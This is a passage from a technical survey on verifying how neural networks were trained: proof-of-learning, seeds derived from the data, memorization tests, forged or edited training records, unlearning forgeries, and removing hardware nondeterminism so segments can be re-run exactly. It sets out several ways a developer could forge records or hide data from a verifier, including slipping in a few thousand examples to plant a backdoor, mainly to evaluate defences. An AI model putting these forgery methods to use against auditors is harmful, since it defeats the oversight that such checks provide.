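Looking for odd statistics in the segments that the verifier doesn't re-run helps little. In *SciCheck*, the forger filled those segments with slightly altered statistics from genuine training. Three detectors then ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. Chang and colleagues got a forged record past an earlier scheme that relied entirely on such statistics. Honest records were supposed to have smaller gaps between checkpoints, but the largest gap was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the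 forged one.

### Making rare cheating unprofitable

For commercial training, it may be enough to make cheating unprofitable. A provider who skips 1% of the work saves little and runs some risk of being caught, while one who skips half saves a lot but will almost certainly be caught. Zhao and colleagues base their scheme on this relation, which they call incentive security. Their verifier repeats a share of the training that shrinks roughly as (log E) / E, where E is the number of epochs, or as 1 / E if the provider also puts down a deposit.

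The reasoning is much weaker when a single altered segment is valuable in itself, for example because it plants a backdoor. *OVIG* gives a formula for the deposit needed to make honesty the better choice. If the verifier has a 6% chance of finding the altered segment and wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest runs, the deposit and the fee together must exceed about 17 times the backdoor's value to the provider. Losing a deposit will hardly deter a state that wants to conceal a forbidden capability.

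### Can a valid proof cost less than training?

All the forgeries so far contain false segments, which a verifier would find by re-running everything with a tight enough threshold. But there could also be a genuine training history, different from the owner's, that leads from random weights to exactly the stolen ones. Every update in it would be correct, so re-running it would not expose the theft. Proof-of-learning is secure against thieves only if finding such a history takes at least as much computation as honest training.

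Fang and colleagues state this as an assumption that they could not prove, and they explain why a proof would be hard. Some simple models have a convex loss with a single lowest point, and everyone who trains such a model to the end arrives there. The loss of a deep network has many low points, with many routes to each. To prove the assumption, someone would have to show that knowing one of these points in advance doesn't reduce the computation needed to find a legitimate route to it. Learning theory has no such result, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove this kind of protocol secure without a better understanding of how deep networks train.

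They did work out one property that a method using less computation than honest training would need to have. Suppose the computation used by honest runs has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, and a thief's method always produces proofs with half the average computation. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most (0.05 / 0.5)² = 1% of honest runs use that little. The thief's proofs would therefore come from a small set that honest training rarely produces. A verifier might be able to recognize them, but nobody has shown how.

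Fang and colleagues measured the reference distance between independent honest runs of ResNet-20 at about 71.5. Each model's weight vector had a length of about 55.5. Two vectors of that length at right angles would be 78.5 apart, so the two models' weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The results for ResNet-50 were similar.

This rules out reaching the stolen weights by luck. It is much weaker evidence about a thief who knows the weights and steers training toward them, so the researchers tested that too. They tried every training image separately, both on a fresh network and on one trained for 200 epochs, and none moved the network closer to the target. Reordering the data was therefore unlikely to help. Synthetic data also failed, because fitting the data tended to conflict with approaching the target. A manipulated optimizer brought the network steadily closer, but after as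 much computation as honest training it was still far away. Three failures by one group on small image classifiers are some reason to believe the assumption, but a better method may exist.

Later work has avoided the question. Zhao and colleagues rely on incentives because they don't expect a provable answer soon. Chang and colleagues assume that reaching the stolen weights takes at least as much work as honest training, unless the training program itself uses those weights. They point out that a program can do this covertly, through a loss function with a hidden term that pulls the model toward the stolen weights. A verifier may not notice this by running the program, so it has to read the code as well.

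Their own test compares the records of rival claimants. The verifier tries to reconstruct data that would have produced each record, trains new models on that data and favors the claimant whose models are most accurate. With the largest reconstructed datasets, the honest record beat the best forgery by 7% to 41%, but with smaller ones a forgery often won. The method can help a court choose between two supposed owners, but a regulator usually has only one developer's record and nothing to compare it with.

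### What carries over to large models

Most of these experiments used networks with far fewer weights than a modern language model. ResNet-20 has about 270,000, and the largest network in *SciCheck* had about 500,000. But the flaws don't depend on size, so the small scale of the experiments is no reason to trust the original checks on a large model. A fixed threshold accepts small enough updates in a network of any size, and a forger can space out checkpoints for a trillion weights the same way as for a thousand, with work that grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

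It is less clear that the repairs work for larger training runs. A scaled threshold works if hardware noise is small compared with a genuine update, but *SciCheck* shows that this condition can fail even for small convolutional networks. *OVIG* reports somewhat encouraging results for a model with billions of weights, but these come from fine-tuning, not a full pretraining run. The arithmetic of random sampling applies at any size, provided that each re-run gives a reliable result.

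The evidence on valid proofs that take little compute is the hardest to generalize, because it comes from networks that started from different random weights. Two developers who fine-tune the same published model start from identical weights, so the large distances between independent runs are weak evidence of how hard it would be for one developer to reach the other's result.

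## Proving which data was used: committed seeds, data order and memorization tests

Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who want to avoid the computation that training requires. A developer that wants to hide its training data may have spare computing power, and it can start from the genuine training record and change only the incriminating parts.

### A stricter definition

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined a stricter kind of protocol for this situation, which they call proof-of-training-data. The prover trains on a dataset D* and obtains the final weights. It then gives the verifier a transcript that names a dataset D. The protocol has to meet two requirements:

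- If the transcript is honest, the verifier accepts it with high probability.
- If D differs from D*, the verifier rejects the transcript with high probability, no matter how the prover forged it, as long as the forgery was computationally feasible.

Any protocol that meets both requirements also works as a proof-of-learning, because the size of the dataset determines how much computation the training took.

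To meet them, a protocol needs two properties. *Uniqueness* means that the prover can't find a second dataset on which training would produce the same weights. *Faithfulness* means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from training on the declared data. Re-execution tests faithfulness but not uniqueness, because a second dataset that produced the same weights would also pass.

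Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed methods fall short of their own definition. The definition counts a dataset as false if it differs from the true one in a single document, but a verifier who repeats only a small part of the training run will almost certainly miss such a difference. They therefore concentrate on transcripts that misstate a substantial share of the data. Detecting these may be enough to enforce a limit on total computation, which small omissions hardly affect, but a copyright dispute may depend on a single document.

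They also assume that the prover will lie only if it expects to get away with it, so a good chance of detection is enough to deter it. They call their tests heuristic and offer them as an initial proposal, without a proof of security.

### Deriving the seed from the data

In the original proof-of-learning protocol, the prover chose the initial weights and the order of the data, and the verifier checked only that the weights looked random. Choi and colleagues take both choices away from the prover by computing the random seed from the dataset:

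s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The prover picks r, a 32-bit number, so that it can do several runs on the same data. It then feeds the seed s into two public pseudorandom generators. One produces the initial weights and the other the order in which the items must appear in training. The last items in this order form the validation set, a sample of comparable data that the prover leaves out of training.

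A verifier who has the hashes can repeat the calculation and compare the results. If the prover arranges the hashes in a tree, it can reveal single items on request and keep the rest private.

Changing one letter of one document changes its hash and therefore the seed, which changes all the initial weights and the position of almost every item in the training order. A prover who has finished training can't replace a document in the record without detection, because the new dataset would require different initial weights and a different order from the ones that produced the checkpoints.

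The seed also blocks forgeries that rely on specially made data. To make a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when the batch is used. But the weights throughout training depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the data, so altering the batch also changes the weights it was designed for. Choi and colleagues know of no way to make data that would work regardless of the weights.

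A forger could still try many seeds, hoping that one leads to the desired final weights. The paper gives an informal argument that this is hopeless for most deep networks. Swapping units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has 100! such arrangements, or about 9 × 10^157. Training from rearranged initial weights produces the same final weights, rearranged in the same way. Random initialization makes all the arrangements equally likely, so a run has almost no chance of ending at one particular arrangement.

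This argument works only if the rearranged networks are far apart, which they aren't for simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. It also doesn't apply when a developer fine-tunes a published model, because the seed then controls only the order of the data.

### Data that does not exist yet

The prover can't compute the seed until it has the complete dataset. If the data arrives in installments, Choi and colleagues let the prover compute a new seed for each one before training on it. Each installment has to be large enough that the prover can't try every order. An installment of ten items, for instance, has only about 3.6 million possible orders.

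They say the protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts at tasks. A developer could commit to each round of attempts before the next update, but this would not show that the round was a fair sample. The developer could have the model make many more attempts than it needed, then commit only to those that change the weights in the way it wants.

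To rule this out, a verifier would also have to check the scoring and how the attempts were generated, for example by regenerating some of them from the logged weights and seeds. Re-executing the updates can confirm that they follow from the recorded attempts and scores, but it can't show where the attempts came from.

This is a serious gap. To enforce the rule Shavit suggested for training models to write code with reinforcement learning, for example, a verifier would need reliable records of the stage that the seed scheme leaves out.

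### Testing what a checkpoint has memorized

The seed is useful only if the verifier can confirm that the prover actually followed the prescribed order. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test than re-running every segment, based on a side effect of training. A network fits the data from its latest updates unusually well, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d

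where d is an item of training data and W is a checkpoint. A positive value means that the network predicts d better than it predicts comparable data from outside the training run. The increase in M from one checkpoint to the next shows the effect more clearly still.

Their main experiments used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. On average, memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after it. The pattern also appeared in a run that went through the data twice, and it disappeared when they tested the checkpoints against a different data order.

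They found the same effect in three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia with checkpoints and the exact order of its training data, so outsiders can test such methods on it. The effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for a method meant for much larger ones. It was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. At that stage it was hard to detect from small samples in the smallest model but still clear in the largest.

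To test the data order, the verifier estimates the median increase in memorization at a checkpoint, using items from the whole training set. It then draws items from the segment that supposedly came just before that checkpoint and counts how many had a larger increase than the median. If the declared order is unrelated to the real one, about half will exceed the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 0.2%. The verifier can pool the results from all the checkpoints, so it needs only a few items from each.

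The test can identify which segment contains an item but not the item's position within it, so the prover has to save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data.

Testing 1% of the data costs only about 1.3% of the original training compute. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on four samples: one from the segment at the checkpoints before and after it, one from the validation set and one from the whole training set. Each sample is 1% of a segment, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step, so the total is

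4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

This doesn't include re-execution. Each of the 18 segments is 5.6% of the training, so re-running even one takes about four times as much compute as all the memorization tests together. The tests mainly help the verifier decide which segments to re-run.

### Spliced runs, invented checkpoints and skipped data

A prover can splice the beginning of one run onto the end of another and omit the data that the second run used before the splice. Choi and colleagues simulated this by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between consecutive checkpoints jumped at the splice, as in the similar forgery that Jia and colleagues described. In an honest run, a checkpoint still fits the data from several earlier segments somewhat better than new data, but the memorization test found no trace in the post-splice checkpoints of the data that the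 transcript listed before the splice.

To avoid the jump, the prover can fill the gap with invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of the weights on either side:

a × later weights + (1 − a) × earlier weights

In another simulation, the researchers trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and invented the rest in this way. They chose the values of *a* so that the validation loss fell exactly as it would have in an honest run, and a verifier who looked only at the loss curve would have noticed nothing. But the invented checkpoints fit the data of the segments before them no better than other data, and the verifier could see this from 1% of the data. The same test worked on the Pythia model with 1 billion weights.

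The prover could respond by briefly training each invented checkpoint on the data it is supposed to have memorized. Choi and colleagues expect this to move the weights far enough to look suspicious, but did not test it.

In data subtraction, the prover lists data that it never used. It may want credit for safety training that it skipped, or it may have used the time to train on something else. Skipped items should look like validation data, because the model never trained on either. The verifier therefore finds a cutoff that, say, 10% of validation items fall below when it measures their increase in memorization. Few of the items that the prover really trained on will fall below it, but about 10% of the skipped ones will. This gives an upper limit:

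share skipped ≤ share of declared items below the cutoff / share of validation items below the cutoff

If 2% of the declared items fall below the cutoff, the prover skipped at most about 2% / 10% = 20% of the segment.

The researchers tried this on GPT-2 segments with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data left out, using samples of 1% and 20 random seeds. The estimates consistently separated honest segments from altered ones, even when only 5% was missing. The method also gave tight limits for the two larger Pythia models, but not for the smallest. A high value gives the verifier a good reason to re-run the segment, but it does not prove that the prover skipped anything, because it is only an upper limit.

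### Undeclared data

Data addition is much harder to detect. A verifier needs a copy of an item to test whether a checkpoint has memorized it, and a prover who secretly trains on extra data will not hand that data over. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, give this as a reason for recording every update during training.

Undeclared data can leave traces that a memorization test misses. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of GitHub code to the first, tenth or last segment of a GPT-2 run. The memorization test on 1% of the declared data showed nothing unusual in either case. But the weights moved noticeably farther in the altered segments than in neighboring segments, and re-running the altered segments gave weights that clearly differed from the logged ones.

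The extra code was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the run's data. Re-execution can thus detect fairly small additions if the verifier picks the right segment. If the prover adds data to most segments, none of them stands out, but a few chosen at random will probably include an altered one. A large addition to one segment will stand out because it changes the weights unusually. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments can escape both checks.

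The prover might also remove as much declared data as it adds, to keep the size of the weight change normal. The test for skipped data should expose this if the prover removes enough. The prover could also hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it declared. The researchers did not explore this second method, so it is unclear whether it would harm the model.

Choi and colleagues are more cautious about this in the published version of the paper than in the preprint. They add that the verifier needs to know how far the weights should have moved in a segment, and that finding this out may require re-running several other segments.

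The protocol is therefore better suited to rules about the length of a run than to rules that a small amount of data can break. A developer would have great difficulty hiding a doubled run in the transcript, but could probably add a single copyrighted book, or a few thousand examples to plant a backdoor, without being caught. Choi and colleagues list both backdoors and copyright violations among the things their method can't yet detect.

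### Reading the data order from a finished model

Some traces of the data order last until the end of training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs the ordered training data and query access to the finished model, but no checkpoints. It is meant for developers who suspect that someone else's model derives from theirs. The test measures the probability the model assigns to each training text and checks whether texts from later in the run tend to score higher. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model can show such a correlation only by chance, so the test gives an exact p-value.

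The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they are clearly detectable over enough texts. The researchers tested more than 40 models, each with 1 to 12 billion weights, that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, another openly documented family. The p-value was at most about 10^-8 for all but six of them. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

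The test also exposed what seems to be an error in a widely used model's documentation. EleutherAI released two sets of Pythia models, one trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on a copy with duplicates removed. The documentation lists pythia-2.8b-deduped in the second set, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found that it matched the data order of the first, with a p-value of 10^-60. The mistake was presumably innocent, but its discovery shows that outsiders can sometimes correct a claim about training data without the developer's help.

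A dishonest prover could cheat on this test if it were free to choose the data order it declares. It could take any collection of texts, measure the probability the finished model assigns to each one, and list them from least to most probable. The seed scheme prevents this because the dataset determines the order.

The prover can still try different values of r and keep the one that fits best. With about 4.3 billion possible values, the best p-value it could expect by luck is around 2 × 10^-10, and it can get more tries by making trivial changes to the data. A verifier should therefore not accept 10^-8 as sufficient, although it would be overwhelming evidence if the prover had only one try, but no prover could reach 10^-60 by searching this way.

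Even a match that strong would not rule out undeclared data.

### Could other data have produced the same weights?

A company may want to remove a single item from its record after training, for example because European privacy law lets people demand that it delete their data. The rigorous way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is expensive. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a company could fake this retraining by changing only the record.

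Each update depends on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. For every batch that contained the unwanted item, the company draws many candidate batches from the rest of its data and substitutes the one that gives the most similar update. The checkpoints stay the same. The researchers compare the training record to an album of photos taken while building a Lego castle, where the builder already has the album and only has to paint over a few bricks in some of the pictures.

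They also proved that, if both datasets come from the same source, a forger can get arbitrarily close by using large enough batches. The average of a large random sample varies little, so two large batches will have almost the same gradient. They concluded that a series of checkpoints alone can't prove that an item wasn't used in training, and that an auditor has to examine the training process itself.

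Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the same idea to deny that a model had trained on a particular item. They produced forged records for at least 98.8% of the items in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. Their method failed for unusual items, which have no close substitutes in the rest of the data. If the data a regulator cares about most is also unusual, forgery may be least useful for hiding it.

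In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Teodora Baluta and colleagues took the opposite position. They worked out conditions under which no other set of items could have produced a given update, and found that every checkpoint they sampled met these conditions. In a summary of the work, Baluta presents it as a way for courts to resolve disputes over copyrighted training data "beyond reasonable doubt".

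The two sides define a successful forgery differently. Thudi and Kong accepted updates that were nearly the same, while Baluta and colleagues required an exact match, arguing that a computer with the original hardware, software and seeds will repeat a calculation without error.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, argue that a verifier can't always insist on zero error, because it may not have the original hardware. They propose counting a forgery as successful if its error is no larger than the errors in honest re-runs. They measured both kinds of error on four small networks with about 1,600 to 5.7 million weights. The table shows the forger's error as a multiple of the largest honest error. Float16 and bfloat16 are number formats that use half as many bits as float32 and are less precise.

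| Number format | Whole batch replaced | One item replaced |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | at least 10,000 times | 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| float16 | at least 10,000 times | 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| bfloat16 | about 100 times | 1 to 10 times |

A verifier who knows how large honest errors are can easily detect a forger who replaces whole batches. Replacing one item is much easier to hide, because the rest of the batch stays the same and makes up most of the average. It is easiest when the model already fits the item well, since the item then has little influence on the update. Existing forgeries were still unreliable, because a forger has to replace the item everywhere it appears in the record, and some of those replacements are much harder than others. But conditions most favor the forger when replacing a single item in a large batch with bfloat16 numbers, and developers commonly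 train large language models under similar conditions.

A theoretical result points the same way. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of all possible data could imitate a given update to within a tolerance ε. Under mild assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of a data item and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance makes the limit about 10^15 times smaller. With a strict tolerance, a forger is thus extremely unlikely to find a suitable item by chance. It would have to construct one, and the authors expect such an item to look odd enough for statistical tests to find. The result is less reassuring if the tolerance is loose, and a verifier who has to allow for hardware errors can't make it as strict as it likes.

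All these forgeries depend on the prover being free to edit the data afterwards. Thudi and colleagues placed no restrictions on data order, but noted that later work could add some. The seed scheme does this by making the seed depend on the dataset, so removing one item changes the required order of everything else and the old checkpoints no longer fit. Choi and colleagues conclude that their scheme rules out forgeries of this kind.

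It does not stop a prover who plans ahead, however. Such a prover can prepare a clean dataset before training, compute the seed from it and follow the prescribed order, but train on a forbidden document whenever a certain harmless one comes up. The seed, the initial weights and the order will pass inspection. A memorization test on 1% of the data will probably not include the harmless document, and one item would reveal little anyway. The verifier can then find the swap only by re-running an affected segment and comparing the resulting weights, which works only if the swap changes them by more than hardware errors do.

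## Re-running a segment when hardware gives slightly different answers

The verifier has to accept small errors because of hardware noise. Without this noise, a verifier that re-ran a segment would detect even one swapped document in it. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to remove the noise, though so far mostly for small models or short stretches of training.

### Where the differences come from

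A computer stores most numbers only approximately. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Around 100,000,000, only every eighth whole number exists, and the chip rounds each result to one of them. The grouping of a sum can therefore change the answer:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

The bracket in the second line should give −99,999,999, but the chip rounds this to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

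Training consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and every entry in the result is a sum of many products. How the products are grouped for adding depends partly on the chip. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) found that the matrix units in NVIDIA's A100 generation add eight products at a time, while those in the later H100 generation add sixteen and keep one more binary digit during the addition.

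Software also affects the results. Libraries contain several versions of each operation and choose among them by matrix size, hardware and measured speed. Some versions let thousands of threads add to a running total in whatever order they finish, so even the same chip can give different answers on different runs. Large runs also split single sums across many chips, so changing the number of chips changes the partial sums.

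Random numbers can also differ between types of GPU, even when the seed is the same. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same seed on five types of GPU and found that PyTorch, a widely used training library, produced identical random numbers on all five only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers.

These differences are tiny at first, but they grow. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion weights on AMD chips and on NVIDIA chips, using 4-bit numbers and the same starting weights and batches. With the vendors' usual software, the two training losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps on web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%.

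Any tolerance wide enough for such differences also lets in false records of the same size, as the attacks in *OVIG* showed.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility, getting it on different hardware. Determinism can add little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues list 2% for a deterministic mode in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for large training runs. A verifier with the same chips in the same arrangement could use this mode to demand an exact match. But a verifier's cluster will usually be much smaller than the prover's, which changes the arrangement and therefore the sums.

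### Fixing the order of every sum

The most direct remedy is to make all hardware add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a software library called RepOps, which adds the terms for each entry of a matrix product one after another in a fixed sequence. Different entries don't affect each other, so the chip can still compute them in parallel. The first version supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. It was much slower than NVIDIA's own routines on small matrices, because fixing the order left much of the chip idle.

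Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn extended the company's RepOps software to a cluster. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s. The software fixes the order in which chips combine their results, and the order of the batches doesn't depend on the number of chips. An auditor can replay any step on one machine, which works through each GPU's share in turn. The machine can use an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip. Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, so RepOps does the same on all hardware.

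Training this way took more than five times as long as it would have with ordinary software. The researchers limited the slowdown by using 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic, but this left the model with a noticeably higher loss than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

Rhyner and colleagues found a more efficient way to get matching results in 4-bit training, by making the order of addition irrelevant. If a chip can hold every intermediate sum without rounding, all orders give the same answer. Numbers in the 4-bit format have so few significant digits that their sums often need no rounding. In one test, 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix-product entries. During training, the software checks whether it can guarantee that each result needs no rounding, and uses a slower exact method when it can't.

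With this method, the AMD and NVIDIA runs matched bit for bit for all 200 steps, including the optimizer's running averages. A run on AMD chips also produced the same weights even as the researchers repeatedly changed the number of GPUs and how the GPUs divided the work. On large inputs, the method was at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. But none of the tests used more than four GPUs, and the speed depends on the data, with steps taking 16–22% longer on source code than on web text.

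Exact arithmetic could also help verify reinforcement learning, where a verifier may need to regenerate the model's attempts at tasks. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that language-model services can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always pick the most probable token. Rhyner and colleagues gave a model 32 questions one at a time and then in groups of four. Grouping changed three answers with ordinary deterministic 16-bit arithmetic and none with their method.

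### Recording which way the prover rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let the order of operations vary and remove its effects afterwards. The prover computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. Two GPUs may disagree in the last few of the 64 bits, but rounding normally removes the difference. This can fail when the result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The prover therefore records which way it rounded in these cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

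This gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2 with 117 million, but it needs a lot of storage. After compression, the log for the image classifier took up to 96 MB per step, about as much as the weights themselves. At that rate, its 100 epochs, or about 78,000 steps, would fill about 7.5 terabytes. The verifier needed only about 25 of the roughly 456 million entries logged per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones it will need.

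The record also gives a dishonest prover some choice over the final model. If *n* results are close enough to halfway between two rounded values, the prover can choose among 2^n sets of rounding decisions and keep the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this attack is weak because all these models come from the agreed data and settings. In their tests, differences between GPUs moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while changing the data order moved them by 133. They leave open what a determined attacker could achieve.

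Arun and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the method assumes hardware errors stay within the extra digits, but nothing guarantees this.

### Simulating the chip

Badash and colleagues leave the prover's computation unchanged and imitate its chip on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details of its matrix units, so they worked out the missing ones by experiment. To find out which products a chip adds first, they gave one group of products huge values that cancel out and made the rest tiny. If the chip adds that group first, the huge values cancel before the tiny ones are added, so the tiny ones aren't lost. Other tests showed how many digits the chip keeps and that it cuts off extra digits instead of rounding them.

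The simulator matched the real chips on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered three generations of NVIDIA chips and three number formats, and the simulator also reproduced multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The verifier needs to know which chip the prover used.

The simulator is extremely slow. On a laptop-class processor, it took 41 to 53 seconds to do one of the large multiplications, which involves about 1.4 × 10^11 operations. An H100 at full speed does the same work in about 0.14 milliseconds, some 300,000 times faster. At the simulator's speed, one training step of Open-1B would take months. The simulator also covers only matrix multiplication and hasn't yet reproduced a whole model. Simulating attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, would require more reverse engineering.

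The times in the table aren't directly comparable across methods, because exact sums were timed against ordinary 4-bit training and the others mostly against 16-bit or 32-bit training.

| Method | Largest test | Prover's training time | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, one GPU | Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights | 1.7 to 4.7 times as long | None |
| Fixed order, cluster | Full training of a model with 1.6 billion weights | 5.2 to 6.8 times | None |
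| Exact sums | 200 steps of a model with 8 billion weights | 1.1 to 1.8 times | None |
| Rounding log | Fine-tuning a model with 117 million weights | 1.2 to 1.4 times | 18 to 96 MB per step |
| Simulated chip | Single matrix multiplications | Unchanged | None |

Some developers may adopt exact reproducibility for their own reasons. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, University of Michigan and ByteDance) uses bit-for-bit comparison to find faults in large training runs, because ordinary signals such as the loss are too noisy to show where a fault began.

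### Settling a dispute by bisection

Once honest computations agree exactly, two parties who disagree about a long run can settle the dispute by having someone check a very small part of it. Suppose a prover and an auditor both run 1,000,000 training steps from the same starting weights and end with different models. Each commits to its state after every step, for example with a Merkle tree, which hashes the states, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains that commits the party to every state.

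The parties first compare their hashes for step 500,000. If the hashes match, they look for the disagreement in the second half of the run; otherwise, they look in the first. They then compare hashes at the middle of that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a million steps take at most 20 rounds to narrow to one, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Both parties began that step with identical weights and finished it with different ones, so at least one of them must have computed it wrongly. A judge runs only that step, a millionth of the training, to find out who did. A party that refuses to reveal a hash loses the dispute.

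This wouldn't work if any hardware noise remained, because two honest parties would differ after the first step or so, and the search would lead the judge to a harmless rounding error.

Storing a million copies of a large model is out of the question, so the parties keep a few checkpoints and recompute the rest as needed. In *Verde*, they compare many hashes per round instead of one. With 100 per round, a million steps take only three rounds. The parties have to repeat about

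1/100 + 1/100² + 1/100³ + … ≈ 1%

of the training. For a model with 8 billion weights, the checkpoints take up a few terabytes. With 20 per round, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes, but the parties repeat about 5% of the training.

Arun and colleagues then narrow the dispute from one step to a single operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The judge needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The task is also small enough for a slow simulator like that of Badash and colleagues, if the simulator covers the disputed operation.

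Bisection depends on at least one party being honest. If everyone submits the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. If several dishonest parties submit different results, the judge will reject all but one and accept a wrong answer. An honest party also has to repeat the whole run, so the total computation at least doubles. A company that pays for fine-tuning might accept this and hire two competing providers. Few organizations could repeat a frontier model's training, and most of them are rivals the developer would least like to give its data to.

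The method is still useful to a verifier who re-runs only a sample of segments. If the verifier reports a mismatch in a segment of 100 steps, the prover may reply that the verifier made a mistake or is lying. The two can find the disputed step in at most seven rounds, and a neutral judge can then settle the dispute without seeing the rest of the run. This protects an honest prover from false accusations, which could be a serious concern between rival states.

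### Who could re-run part of a frontier run

Donaghy and colleagues want the public to audit Open-1B, with many volunteers each checking a few steps. At the speed they measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the entire run. Volunteers can split this work only because the team published all the data and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and any step that nobody replays remains unverified.

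A frontier developer will not publish these things, and few outsiders have the machines to re-run a segment. Just holding a 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model in memory would take 42 of the 288-gigabyte AMD chips that Rhyner and colleagues used.

The time required depends heavily on the length of the segments. For a training run of 10^26 operations in 78,000 updates, a verifier with 1,000 H100s working at 40% of their full speed would take about 53 minutes to re-run one update. Sixty segments of 100 updates each would take more than seven months, while 60 single updates would take a little over two days. Either sample has about a 95% chance of exposing a record that is 5% false.

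Exact reproducibility makes it practical to check single updates. The prover can publish a hash of the weights and optimizer state after every update and save full checkpoints only occasionally. When the verifier picks an update, the prover recomputes the state just before it from the nearest checkpoint. The verifier confirms that this state matches its published hash, performs the update and compares the result with the next hash. With noisy hardware, the recomputed state would not match its published hash.

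For Open-1B, hashing after every update took about six seconds each time and reduced training speed by 22%. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of this overhead by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

Whoever re-runs an update needs the weights and some of the data. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the developer is willing to show its model to the auditor. Rival states negotiating with each other may have no such auditor, so Shavit proposed the isolated cluster that both sides trust. If the prover sends the full transcript to this cluster, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, the verifier can check almost any property of the run, including the architecture, settings and data.

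The prover would thus put its most valuable secrets in one place, which would need to be physically secure against both sides. Exact matching helps protect those secrets because the cluster only has to output a yes or no, whereas a distance between weights might reveal something about the weights.

Neither side can easily be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the chips. If training gives identical results on different makes of chip, the two sides could each supply some of the chips and compare hashes of the results inside the cluster. A tampered chip would then be useful only if the other side's chips produced the same false result. Rhyner and colleagues have shown that two makes can give identical results, but only on a few chips and for 200 steps.

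No such cluster exists yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists building one as an unsolved problem in verification, along with detecting code and data written to fool partial re-execution. Exact reproducibility doesn't solve the second problem, because a program that copies the next checkpoint from a file disguised as training data will give exactly the same result on every machine. To rule this out, the verifier has to examine the program and its inputs as well as re-run them, and may need to do so inside the cluster to keep the developer's code secret.

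## Signed records made while training runs

A prover who hands over a transcript after training has had months to prepare it. Before committing to a version, the prover can try other datasets, adjust checkpoints and keep whichever result looks best. *OVIG* does not prevent this, because the provider saves checkpoints during training but publishes its commitment to them only at the end.

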